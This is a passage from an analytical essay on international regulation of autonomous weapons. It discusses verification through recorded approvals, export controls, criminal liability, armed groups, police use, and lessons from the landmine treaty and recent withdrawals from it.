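Ten recordings would give a 40% chance and fifty would give 92%. This works only if the inspectors choose the attacks from a complete list. A state that left its worst attacks off the list would pass, unless survivors or wreckage showed that an attack had taken place. The hash also proves only that nobody changed the recording after the state submitted it, so it would not expose a recording that was already false.

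Even an accurate record would show only that a person approved the attack, not whether they had thought about it. If the record included how long each approval took, inspectors could at least spot a pattern of hasty approvals like the one reported in Gaza.

### Exports, prosecutions and armed groups

Export controls are unusual because they require exporters to consider how the future controllers are likely to behave. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a member to export weapons if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In less certain cases, the exporter has to assess the risk of serious violations and refuse if the risk is overriding. The exporter can judge a buyer by its past conduct, without having to know what its generals believe. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the treaty.

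The December draft included a rule against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the diversion of weapons to other users. The rule would have missed many bad buyers anyway, because it did not cover weapons that can be used lawfully, and a ruler can commit crimes with those too.

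Criminal law could cover more conduct if the treaty made it a crime to break the rules on control, as two earlier agreements on mines did with their own rules. The CCW's own protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires states to punish people who violate it and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. The separate landmine treaty of 1997 requires penalties for any activity it prohibits. On the second model, an officer would commit a crime by releasing a weapon without a time limit, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that he meant to hit anyone. The rule would also cover the commander who sends out a weapon that has already hit two buses, who may not be guilty of a war crime under existing law. Enforcement would still depend on governments prosecuting their own officers.

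Armed groups cannot join a treaty. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that weapons that target people may become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminal organisations to get. A treaty can reduce the number of these weapons that they capture or buy from states. It can do much less to stop a group from adding image-recognition software to a shop-bought drone.

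Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, has persuaded about fifty armed groups to sign a pledge not to use anti-personnel mines. A group that hopes to govern a country one day has a reason to sign and to be seen keeping its word, but a group that kills civilians to spread fear does not.

### Police use

The CCW deals with armed conflict, and the final September text refers only to the law of war, while earlier versions covered all international law. Neither would therefore cover a government that used autonomous weapons against protesters, although the loss of soldiers who might refuse orders would matter most there. Human rights law would still apply. It allows force only as a last resort, so the ICRC thinks weapons designed to target people would probably be incompatible with it.

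The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves this gap by forbidding soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but letting police use it on crowds. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people in war could similarly let a government keep them for policing at home. The ICRC's wording would avoid this because it forbids states to develop the weapons "in all circumstances", so the police would have none to deploy.

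### The landmine treaty under pressure

An anti-personnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon. Once a soldier has armed it, it explodes when someone steps on it. The ICRC's phrase "presence, proximity or contact" closely follows the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines completely.

That treaty also followed a disappointment in the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed only to restrict mines, so Canada and others negotiated a ban outside it, where they didn't need the consent of the major military powers. The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, but the United States used almost no mines in the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, so the norm may have had some effect on outsiders too. Some observers and former military officials now want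 states to prepare to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW as well, according to Infocom. Russia, China and the United States would probably stay out of that one too.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which is not a member and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Their leaders presumably still cared whether mines maim children, but they had concluded that a Russian invasion would be worse and that mines would help prevent one.

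Ukraine, a member already at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, but it allows withdrawal on six months' notice. If the country is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war. The drafters had foreseen that governments would most want to leave when they were fighting, but Ukraine's government disregarded the clause.

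These cases count against relying on a treaty in the wars where autonomous weapons would be most tempting. But about 160 countries stayed in the mine treaty, so the cases do not show that the norm has collapsed. The five that left did so openly, after public debate, and their neighbours had months of warning. Mines also take time to manufacture and lay, whereas a government that wanted to abandon limits on autonomous weapons could change the software in secret and remain a member.

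The pressure would probably also be greater than it was with anti-personnel mines. Many armies gave up mines after deciding they could manage without them, whereas the leading military powers are investing heavily in autonomy. A ban would have a better chance if it came before armies depended on autonomous weapons, which is a reason not to spend another decade on talks.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons in November or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Under the CCW's own withdrawal rule, a country must give a year's notice and stays bound until the end of any war it is then fighting. The rule would apply to a protocol, and a government losing a war would have the same motive to ignore the rule.
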